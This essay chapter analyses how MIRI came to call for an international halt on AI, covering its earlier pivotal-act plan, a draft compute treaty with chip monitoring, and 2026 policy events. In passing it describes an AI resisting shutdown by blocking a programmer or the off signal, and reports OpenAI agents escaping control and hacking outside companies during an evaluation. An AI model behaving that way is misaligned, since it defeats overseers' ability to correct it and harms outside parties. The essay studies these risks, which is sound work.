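This conversation shows how closely the two judgments of feasibility were connected. Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to do the work itself *because* he expected nothing from governments or from the rest of the field. He was not confident that the work would succeed, and when Muehlhauser raised the obvious objection that a nonprofit could hardly beat the whole world to AI, Yudkowsky said that he didn't really think in those terms. He saw a problem and tried to direct resources at it. (Wei Dai has since argued that the plan was bad from the start, however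 hard alignment turned out to be.)

MIRI hoped to make a superintelligence look after the whole future, but it did not yet know how to build an AI that would let people turn it off. One example in the discussion was an AI with the goal of building the highest possible stack of red blocks. If a programmer reaches for its off switch, the AI has a reason to block the programmer's hand, because it can't add blocks once it is off. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an AI that plans ahead but still lets people shut it down, even after it rewrites its own code. Steinhardt suggested a rule that the AI must shut down whenever a certain signal appears. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could obey this rule and still stop the programmer from sending the signal. Steinhardt ended up distinguishing an easy version of the problem, which he found uninteresting, from a hard one that depended on several other unsolved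 problems.

### A limited AI that would buy time

By 2017 MIRI had settled on a smaller target. In its fundraising appeal that year, MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run future and worked backwards, asking at each step what would most likely have led to it:

- People would first need a long stable period in which to improve their judgment, work out what future they wanted and solve the rest of alignment.
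- To get that period, someone would have to end the time of acute risk, during which a careless project could destroy everyone.
- That would take some new technology, and MIRI thought its likeliest source was an AI that could safely carry out a few tasks in science and engineering.
- The AI should have only the abilities it needed for those tasks, since every further ability would make it harder to align.

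This was the plan for a pivotal act. MIRI described a project that would build the AI, but did not say that it would run the project itself. The project would need strong security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and a big enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety. Its developers would also have to be able to explain what every part of their system was doing. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. Its own contribution would be to help steer the field, early on, toward kinds of AI that people could understand.

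Despite the change of policy, the 2017 plan resembles the 2023 demand. In both, someone first stops the rest of the world from building dangerous AI, and humanity then takes as long as it needs. The main difference is that the 2017 plan relied on an aligned machine to make this possible, while the 2023 demand relied on governments.

MIRI planned a long stable period before the transhuman future, and warned that anyone who rushed to settle humanity's long-run future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. This is good evidence that it was willing to accept delay. The evidence is not conclusive, because a limited AI might have produced new medicines in the meantime, making the wait less harmful than it would be under a treaty. MIRI didn't say whether it expected this.

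In a footnote, MIRI added that there were less likely paths to a good outcome that still deserved some of the world's resources, but it didn't name them. An international agreement may have been one, though MIRI was not asking for an agreement in 2017.

### "Largely failed"

MIRI had been pursuing a new line of research since early that year. Developers of modern AI use a method called gradient descent, in which a computer makes many small adjustments to a system until its answers improve. This produces systems that work well but that nobody fully understands. MIRI's leaders wanted a different foundation for advanced AI that would let developers see how the system was thinking. Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky's group in 2013 that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because making an AI's workings transparent was easier than he thought. The new research was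 partly an attempt to find out whether transparency was easier to achieve than he had thought.

MIRI had much more money for this than before. Its spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, although part of the increase paid for moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly. Soares thought alignment researchers had a deadline, because other people would build general AI whether or not anyone knew how to align it. He therefore thought a slow project was worth abandoning if a different one might finish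 in time.

MIRI's research leaders had been pessimistic about most other alignment proposals before their own project failed, and they remained so afterwards. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began looking for something new.

MIRI kept most of this work private, so outsiders can't easily judge which of Soares's three explanations is right. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one employee, giving a personal view, called a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing. Those dates extend a year past Soares's announcement, so either MIRI made one more attempt or the employee was describing the same one with imprecise dates.

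Yudkowsky became even more pessimistic over the next year and a half. In late 2021, in a passage that MIRI quoted in its 2024 strategy update, he wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He thought people could only hope for a miracle that proved part of his thinking wrong, and prepare to use it. His April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" said that humanity was not going to solve alignment. It proposed that people work to improve the odds of survival anyway, however slightly, and count each improvement as dying with more dignity. That June, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" gave many reasons to expect that an attempt to align a superintelligence would fail. Yudkowsky still thought that survival required somebody to perform a pivotal act, but he knew of no good way to align an AI that could do it.

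### The reasons MIRI gave

In January 2024, MIRI explained why it had changed its strategy. It wrote that until recently it had had "much more hope" in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous ones, despite how little technical progress anyone had made, because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult to reach and enforce. MIRI had since become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its efforts to persuade the public had gone better than it expected.

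While calling for a halt, MIRI wrote that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. People would reason this way if they had come to support a halt because their other plans had failed.

But the admission doesn't prove that MIRI's confidence in alignment changed more than its confidence in a halt. Suppose MIRI had once given alignment a 2% chance of success and a halt a 0.1% chance, and now gave them 1% and 3%. It could truthfully have made every statement in the update, even though its estimate for alignment had only halved while its estimate for a halt had risen thirtyfold. MIRI published no such figures, so readers need other evidence to tell which change mattered more.

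The clearest sign comes from the online discussion of the update, where a commenter who referred to MIRI as "we" was comfortable relying on the premise that people "won't crack open alignment in time". He added that without it he would be much less keen on government intervention. He was speaking only for himself, but the failure of alignment research was necessary to his support. Another commenter had worried that if MIRI based its whole message on the difficulty of alignment and researchers then seemed to make progress, even illusory progress, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other arguments. The reply was that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

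MIRI's expectations about timing also made alignment look less feasible. In the autumn of 2023 it polled most of its researchers on when they expected general AI. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52. Yudkowsky had suggested in TIME that making superintelligence safe could take thirty years or more. If the median and his estimate were both about right, researchers would have less than a third of the time they needed unless someone gave them more. Some of MIRI's staff had also become more pessimistic because of the launches of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they took as evidence that people might need few or no new ideas to build an AI that could destroy the world.

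Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, published her dissent in a footnote to the same update. She agreed that MIRI could usefully push for regulation in the short term, but thought research was what it did best and it should hire more people to do experiments. She wanted that research to support regulation, for instance by working out safety standards and ways to measure whether an AI met them. She thought government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. She expected more from influencing those companies and building a consensus among researchers than from any substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

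She disagreed with MIRI's leaders about what would work, because she had less faith than they did in what a public campaign could achieve soon. She didn't object that a halt would postpone the transhuman future, or claim that alignment was nearly solved. Someone can therefore be as worried about AI as MIRI is and still not make a halt their main work, because they doubt that the politics will succeed.

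### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how a loss of hope in alignment could reverse a policy without any other change. Let *a* be the chance that things end well if people put alignment first and don't seek a halt. Let *h* be the chance that things end well if they seek a halt first. Let *d* be the cost of delay, the same share of a good future's value that *c* stood for earlier. Someone should then prefer the halt when

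*h*(1 − *d*) > *a*, that is, when *d* < 1 − *a*/*h*.

The numbers in this table are invented, and nobody at MIRI has endorsed them.

| Chance with alignment first (*a*) | Chance with a halt first (*h*) | When to prefer the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.01 | Never |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | Never |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | If *d* is below 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.03 | If *d* is below about 0.83 |

Someone who thinks alignment has a 20% chance of success and a halt has a 1% chance should refuse the halt even if he doesn't mind waiting at all, because alignment is more likely to succeed. He should also refuse if he can't stand to wait a day, so we can't tell from his refusal how much he minds delay. If the chance of a halt rises to 3%, he should still refuse.

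If he instead comes to think that alignment has only a 0.5% chance of success, and still gives the halt 1%, he should switch to the halt unless he thinks waiting would destroy at least half of the future's value. If he gives the halt 3%, he should switch unless he thinks waiting would destroy about five-sixths of that value. So a person can go from refusing a halt to demanding one without thinking it has become more likely to succeed.

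The illustrative figures in Yudkowsky's 2001 reply to Leitl fit the same form, with an *a* of 0.80 and an *h* of about 0.41. On those figures he had to refuse regardless of what he thought of delay, so the refusal is no evidence of how much he minded waiting in 2001. The evidence for that is in what he wrote about waiting, such as his remark about his grandparents.

The model leaves out a good deal:

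- It treats the two policies as alternatives. MIRI has never stopped doing research entirely, and a campaign for a halt might attract people to alignment or drive them away from it.
- It counts every outcome as either good or worthless. A world that survives but never builds superintelligence has to fit in as a good future with a very high cost of delay. People who would be happy to live in that world would put the cost much lower than MIRI does.
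- It applies the cost of delay to every good outcome of the halt policy. If governments refused to agree and researchers then happened to solve alignment anyway, there might be no delay at all.
- It assumes that people choose by multiplying chances and values, which few people do when they decide what to spend their lives on.

A more serious problem is that *a* and *h* are not independent. Everyone at MIRI hopes that a halt will end with an aligned superintelligence, so somebody would still have to solve alignment later. If Yudkowsky had concluded that no one could ever solve it, his estimate for a halt should have fallen along with his estimate for alignment, except for the value of surviving without superintelligence. The explanation works best if he lost hope only that alignment would be solved in time, which MIRI says is what happened. Yudkowsky and Soares have little hope that unenhanced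 researchers could solve it however long they had, so for them *h* depends on human enhancement to keep it from falling too.

### December 2020 to March 2023

In the model, failed alignment research could have been enough to reverse MIRI's policy. We can test whether it was by looking at the period between Soares's announcement in December 2020 and Yudkowsky's article in TIME in March 2023. For most of that time, MIRI's leaders were losing hope in alignment, while public interest in the danger did not grow. If losing hope was enough, they should have called for a halt soon afterward.

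In December 2020, MIRI listed three research strategies it might adopt: housing many different approaches to alignment, committing to one entirely new approach, or carrying its old ideas into later work. According to its 2024 update, over the next two years it looked for better plans, continued some of its older research on a smaller scale, talked with other people working on the danger, and wrote up its views.

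The first part of this period is a weak test, because a research group that has lost faith in one project will naturally try another, and Soares still hoped to find one with a real chance of working. In the model's terms, *a* had fallen but may still have been well above *h*.

This view is much harder to support from April 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, because he then waited almost a year to call for a halt. In "AGI Ruin" he explained why people couldn't simply decide not to build general AI. He argued that the chips were everywhere and that researchers kept improving the algorithms and publishing them. If all the leading laboratories held back, they would only postpone the deadline, because weaker groups could build it later unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. This is close to his 2001 argument about the country, the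 faction and the hacker in a basement. He had gained and lost hope in Friendly AI since then, but his main objection to a halt had hardly changed.

Unlike his refusal in 2001, this one helps show Yudkowsky's reasons. If he gave alignment about a 0.5% chance of success, he could reasonably decline to seek a halt only if he thought a halt was even less likely to succeed, or that delay would be extremely harmful. Harm from delay is the less plausible reason. He had wished for more time in 2013, MIRI had planned for a long stable period in 2017, and his objection in "AGI Ruin" was that a halt wouldn't hold. So the feasibility of a halt must also have mattered, and the failure of alignment research was not enough on its own to change his choice.

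A defender of the view could reply that people don't reconsider their policies every month. Yudkowsky had opposed campaigns to stop AI for more than twenty years, and he was giving up the work of his adult life. By his own account, he had once avoided updating his plans for six years. A one-year delay would not be surprising, and he might have come to support a halt in 2023 even if the public had remained indifferent.

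This is possible, but "Death with Dignity" counts against it. In that post, Yudkowsky asked readers to look for anything that would raise the odds of survival, even very slightly. If he had thought then that campaigning for a halt would raise those odds more than further research, he should have recommended it. He had the chance to reconsider his policy and announced what he called a new strategy, but that strategy was not to seek a halt.

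Something else must have changed between June 2022 and March 2023. MIRI later named the response to the TIME article as one of the reasons for its new strategy. That may explain why the organization followed Yudkowsky later in 2023, but the response came too late to explain why he wrote the article. He had seen some encouraging signs beforehand, however. He mentioned in TIME that many people outside the field, when they first heard about the danger, reacted more sensibly than he and his colleagues had expected.

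## Whether a halt became more achievable

In June 2022 Yudkowsky still thought that nobody could hold AI back, but nine months later he asked governments to halt it. If he had refused to call for a halt until then because it looked impossible, something should have made it look more achievable. By 2023 the most capable AI depended on equipment that inspectors could find, which he had not expected in 2001, and people outside the field had begun to take the danger seriously.

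### From the basement to the data center

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought a ban would be hardest to enforce against a lone hacker with a cheap computer, because no government can inspect every basement. Companies now train their most capable AIs on thousands of specialised chips, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Bill Hibbard told Yudkowsky in 2003 that the most powerful AIs would run on enormous computers owned by corporations and governments, and so far he has been right.

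The chips also come from very few companies. In a May 2026 interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, Bourgon pointed out that one company builds the machines that make the chips and one company makes nearly all the chips. He thinks it is probably easier to stop someone from building a very large data center than to stop a country from enriching uranium, because uranium is "just rocks in the ground" and centrifuges are not all that complicated. A country would have to reproduce most of an industry to make its own advanced AI chips.

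The computation used to train one recent model shows how far this is from the hacker. Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ of them. Yudkowsky estimated in 2001 that a chip could do about a billion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would have needed more than 120 million years to train DeepSeek-R1.

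This doesn't quite prove him wrong. He claimed that AI would keep getting easier until a hacker could do it, not that one could with the computers of 2001, and it does keep getting easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and about one 59,000th of the original number after ten. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Cheaper chips add to the problem because the same money buys more operations every year.

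Lone hackers may become a concern again. Bourgon noted that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that AI could become radically more efficient. He could imagine someone with a brilliant idea or two building an unprecedented AI on four desktop computers. He therefore described an agreement as a stopgap that might last ten or twenty years, not fifty. He thinks it is impossible to permanently prevent people from building superintelligence.

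Ten or twenty years is much less than the thirty or more that Yudkowsky suggested in TIME. If enhancement requires gene editing, the first edited children would still be at school when Bourgon's stopgap ended.

### The draft agreement

A draft by Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team sets out how a halt could use the bottleneck in chips while it lasts. The plan starts with the United States and China because neither can stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

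The two governments would therefore lead a coalition and be the first members of the council that runs it. They could add other powerful states to the council, and would try to bring every country into the agreement. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out could face economic sanctions.

The central rules limit the size of training runs:

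- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train an AI at all.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², they can do as they like.

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and too high a limit could be fatal. They expect negotiators to argue about the numbers.

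To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (standard Nvidia AI chips), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the data centers. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether someone was training a new AI or only running an existing one, so the coalition could permit more uses with fewer inspections.

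Sixteen unmonitored chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (a rough and fairly generous figure), would together need about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after three years the same chips could match the result in about four weeks.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. It would forbid work that leads toward superintelligence or undermines the inspections, but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar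 algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

This looks like the weakest part of the scheme. An inspector can count chips, but some of the ideas that would make AI more efficient are theoretical, and Bourgon admits that such work would be very hard to detect. He hopes a taboo would help. Tens of thousands of people could make heritable changes to a child's genes, he said, yet scientists agreed not to, and the few who do it lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. That taboo seems to have worked well without a police state. But it is an awkward example for MIRI, because gene editing is one of the likelier ways to produce the enhanced researchers that Soares and Yudkowsky are counting on.

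Inspections are meant to catch cheating, but they can't stop a country that openly refuses to halt. For that case, Scher and colleagues propose export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then diplomacy and sanctions, and finally "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the country's work. Yudkowsky had earlier discussed airstrikes explicitly.

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that better AI or new methods of building it could make the agreement useless. They also list its drawbacks: people would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers over researchers and data centers. They think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since it could leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence.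 Because the agreement leaves existing chips intact, a country that withdrew could start training almost at once. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues doubt that governments would accept this.

They also describe a dilemma that inspections might not resolve. Leaders who suspect a rival of running a secret project may have to either keep the agreement and perhaps lose to that project, or abandon the agreement to build a superintelligence themselves. The halt could then fail even if the suspicion was false.

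### Whether anyone could enforce it

Jeremie and Edouard Harris share much of MIRI's alarm but don't think a treaty will happen. Their company, Gladstone AI, published the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk, and they have since interviewed leading arms control negotiators. In Shapira's interview with the brothers, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

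The point about the Senate is strong against a formal treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote, but weaker against a halt, because American presidents often make agreements with other governments without submitting them as treaties. A later president can drop such an agreement more easily, however. The Harrises themselves expect President Trump to negotiate a slowdown directly with Xi Jinping after an accident that kills many people, such as a month-long power failure that affects 93 million people and causes two million deaths.

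Their doubt about verification is more serious. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bourgon answered that two leaders who wanted to stop could begin with simple methods, such as putting inspectors in each other's data centers or inviting a third party to inspect them. He said the draft borrows surprise inspections from the treaties that reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the idea of declared, monitored facilities from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

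Simple methods are cruder, as he acknowledged. An inspector who can't tell harmless work from dangerous work has to stop both. Better chips would help. For instance, a chip could carry a licence that expires every month unless its owner renews it online. Bourgon thinks most of the hardware for this already exists, and that the main thing missing is a design an untrusted owner couldn't tamper with. Engineers are also working on sealed enclosures that destroy the chip if someone opens them.

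So the lack of verification technology would make a halt more expensive, because governments would have to shut down more than necessary, but a halt would still be possible as long as inspectors knew where the chips were. The main difficulty is hidden chips, because inspectors can't visit buildings they don't know about. Scher and colleagues accept that some owners will refuse to declare their chips. They argue that large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments come to see how much is at stake. If they are right, an agreement will become harder to enforce the longer it is delayed.

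Enforcement therefore depends largely on how much the two governments want it. If both were afraid enough, they could accept intrusive inspections and crude shutdowns. Even perfect chips would not help otherwise, because nobody would agree to install them.

### The reception of 2023

Public interest in the danger grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The response to Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless surprised MIRI. His TIME article in March was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI said that the public and policymakers were more receptive to the argument than it had expected, and it called their reactions "pretty reasonable".

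People responded to the Bankless interview about a month before the TIME article appeared. MIRI doesn't say that this response persuaded Yudkowsky to call for a halt, but it is the kind of evidence that could have, and he had nothing like it when he wrote "AGI Ruin" in June 2022.

Scientists with no connection to MIRI then made the concern respectable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, warned about it publicly. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and other public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no policy, so people could sign it and go on building more powerful AI, as the chief executives did.

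When Bourgon attended the Senate forum that autumn, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a doomsday scenario. Senators and their staff took notes. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the start of the year. It also hoped the year's work would lay the groundwork for stronger measures later, for example after a major disaster short of extinction.

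The changes MIRI reported from 2023 were all in what people were willing to discuss. No government had proposed a halt. MIRI said the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year before, so the public response seems to have moved its view of a halt from nearly hopeless to slightly better.

Bourgon has since spent more than two years talking to policymakers in Washington. He said in May 2026 that many of them told him it sounded crazy when he explained that the companies plan to automate AI research and have their AIs solve the safety problems along the way. He also said he saw no political will for a halt and didn't know how to create it.

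### Late 2026

Two months after that interview, an event came close to testing whether a frightening incident would change this. In July, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked outside companies during an evaluation, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe the hack as the climax of a year in which agents had been getting out of OpenAI's control since May, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the anniversary of the book. They complain that the public only learned in August how serious it had been.

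The response was larger than anything in 2023. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column from November, reports that "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of AI companies, had passed 1,300 signatures. According to the column, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September calling for slower gains in capability, and within days Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had backed him.

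OpenAI also paused part of its own training for two weeks in August. In September, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Later that month, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing among other things to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Townhall's columnist liked it partly because it "staves off a complete stalling" of AI while China keeps working. He also hoped it would end the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law. Antitrust law is an obstacle to voluntary restraint, since rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking it. A government that wanted a slowdown could remove that obstacle fairly easily.

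In September, the United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, and that Bessent said the United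 States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

None of this is a halt, because no one has banned anyone in either country from training a more powerful AI, even temporarily. The employees want tools for slowing down, and Amodei wants slower progress. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and will decide when to resume. The White House accord lets evaluators see the work without limiting how capable the next model may be. The dialogue with China covers testing, warnings and weapons.

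Trump has also said that he doesn't want a halt. In September, at the time of his earlier summit with Xi, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

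Bourgon had guessed in May that Trump hadn't spent much time on the arguments, and that he might enjoy striking a deal to protect the world if he came to believe them. That is still possible, but Trump had by then met Xi three times that year and seen what OpenAI's agents could do, and still opposed restrictions.

The dialogue nevertheless gives the two governments a regular way to talk about AI, which Bourgon had said was missing. He wanted the talks to start with small agreements that are easy to check. His example was a promise by both countries to keep companies from publishing models with dangerous abilities, such as expert hacking. Anyone could verify that promise by looking at what the companies release. The staged version of MIRI's draft also starts with transparency and confidence-building and reaches a ban only later. A channel for reporting incidents would fit the first stage.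 But arms control has usually taken many years to develop this way, and Bourgon doubts that there are ten or twenty years to spare.

Opinion outside the White House has gone further. Townhall's columnist, who opposes a halt, cites a September poll in which a majority, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate stop to superintelligence development. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Answering a poll doesn't commit anyone to act, and one member of Congress can't pass a law, but in 2001 hardly anyone outside a few mailing lists had an opinion on the subject.

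Experts who want restraint tend to ask for less than MIRI does. Paul Christiano, who in 2013 thought Yudkowsky's case for slower growth very improbable, now puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In his November lectures, he argued that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more when it matters (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Its members told Axios that they were recommending what would be good, even though their audience would probably not listen (*First look*).

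Their plan needs much of the same monitoring as MIRI's, since someone has to check that both countries are keeping to the agreed speed. If governments built a monitoring system for a slowdown, they could also use it for a halt.

### How much of the 2001 claim survives

Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could stop AI rested on several arguments, and they have aged differently.

He was wrong about the equipment, at least for the first quarter of a century. The draft agreement leaves ordinary computers alone and controls a kind of chip that few people own, so a ban does not yet have to stop progress in computing. But this works only while AI needs such chips. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary computers to become dangerous eventually if research continues. They aren't sure that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Cheap computing, the basis of his argument,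 therefore still limits how long a halt can last, and how long depends on how well governments can suppress research.

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds against relinquishment, and MIRI still accepts it. When Bourgon says nobody can prevent superintelligence forever, he is agreeing with what Yudkowsky told Joy.

His doubt that "we" were united enough to refuse a technology is harder to judge. No government has yet agreed to refuse this one, but the historical record is mixed. Bourgon points out that in the 1950s many intelligent people expected nuclear weapons to spread until somebody used them, and that governments then negotiated limits. He believes *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, did much to bring President Reagan to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, added that governments had greatly slowed nuclear power. Bourgon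 accepted the example, though he called the slowdown a tragedy. But he concedes that everyone had seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence, and that AI brings far greater economic benefits than nuclear weapons did. The events of 2026 show that governments will talk about the danger, but not that any government will give up those benefits to avoid it.

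The blogger Scott Alexander has raised an objection close to Yudkowsky's old warning that a failed campaign could do harm by leaving AI to the reckless. As Zvi summarises him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, in which case survival may depend on companies that take alignment seriously. He therefore opposes telling those companies and their employees to stop regardless of what their rivals do. Zvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who quit while raising the alarm do have an effect. Alexander's objection counts against stopping alone, but much less against an agreement that also binds rivals, which is what MIRI asks for.

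"Impossible" was therefore too strong a word for a temporary halt, though nobody has shown that one is likely. The timing complicates the view that Yudkowsky refused because a halt looked impossible. By June 2022 the most capable AI already depended on large clusters of chips, which made a halt easier to check, but he still argued in an essay that month that the chips were everywhere and a halt would fail. Of the developments that made a halt look more achievable, only the public response came between that essay and the TIME article. It can't have raised his hopes much, because he asked for the halt without expecting to get it.

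## Whether the goals coloured the early judgment

In June 2022 Yudkowsky gave nearly the same reasons for thinking a halt impossible as he had in 2001, although by then companies were training the most advanced AI in buildings that inspectors could find. He may have been right about what mattered most, or he may have stopped checking whether his reasons still held. He had wanted superintelligence badly since he was a teenager, so he may not have looked very hard for ways to hold it back.

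### How to recognise a coloured judgment

A goal colours someone's judgment of feasibility if the same person, with the same evidence but without the goal, would have made a different estimate. Being wrong isn't enough, since people also misjudge things in which they have no stake. A strong dislike of waiting isn't enough either, because it can affect which policy someone supports without changing his estimate, as when he says that a halt would work but that he couldn't bear the delay.

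Yudkowsky's wish for superintelligence could have led him to underestimate the chance of a halt or overestimate the chance of building a Friendly AI. Either mistake would have made a halt look like the worse choice.

Nobody can find out what he would have thought without his hopes, so the evidence has to be indirect. A coloured judgment would be more likely if:

- he demanded much more of the option he disliked than of the one he liked;
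- he passed over alternatives that people around him knew about and that would have met his own objections;
- informed people with the same facts came to a different estimate.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Disagreement is especially hard to interpret because its significance depends on what the other people wanted. Leitl was also a transhumanist, and he asked for a delay in 2001, so people with transhumanist goals didn't have to think a delay was hopeless. The cadets and staff at West Point had no obvious wish for superintelligence, yet they told Chalmers that their government wouldn't try to prevent it. Both cases suggest that the goals didn't generally determine people's judgment, though they may have determined Yudkowsky's.

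### Two standards of proof

In the policy chapter of 2001, Yudkowsky said people supported relinquishment because they felt a need to "flinch away" from a risk on hearing of it. The same kind of explanation could be given for his own opposition to relinquishment, since a person who has longed for a technology for years has at least as strong a motive to find reasons for not stopping it.

He also held the two plans to very different standards. A ban had to hold against a lone hacker in a basement, and he wouldn't believe in it until the whole world had given up nuclear weapons. He asked for no comparable proof that a small group could build a Friendly AI. Yet he thought creating any AI required an intelligence far above the human level, and only a year earlier he had hoped to have one by 2010.

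The figures in his reply to Leitl, though only illustrative, suggest the same. He gave a halt a 1% chance of success and going ahead an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Nobody knew how to build a Friendly AI at the time, and late in 2002 he admitted that he didn't.

This difference can reasonably be defended, because it makes sense to accept longer odds when there is less to lose. People buy lottery tickets at odds they would never accept when betting their house. Yudkowsky believed that a failed ban would hand AI to reckless people, while a Friendly AI project that made no progress would leave the world roughly as it was.

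But a team that built an AI and wrongly believed it was Friendly could kill everyone, which is worse than building nothing, so the defence works only if the team could tell that it wasn't ready. Carl Shulman, another participant in these debates, argued in about 2011 that a small, careful team could tell. He expected it to adopt very high standards of proof and to abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. The LessWrong commenter Habryka, who had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, cited this prediction in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He thought Shulman had been right, because MIRI gave up its confidential research when it saw that the work was failing.

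That is a good point about MIRI in 2020, but it applies less well to Yudkowsky in 2001. By his own account, he carefully avoided updating his plans for the six years up to late 2002. He does seem to have applied scrutiny unevenly in those years, and this affected his confidence in Friendly AI at least as much as it affected his doubts about a halt.

### Why enhancement did not come first

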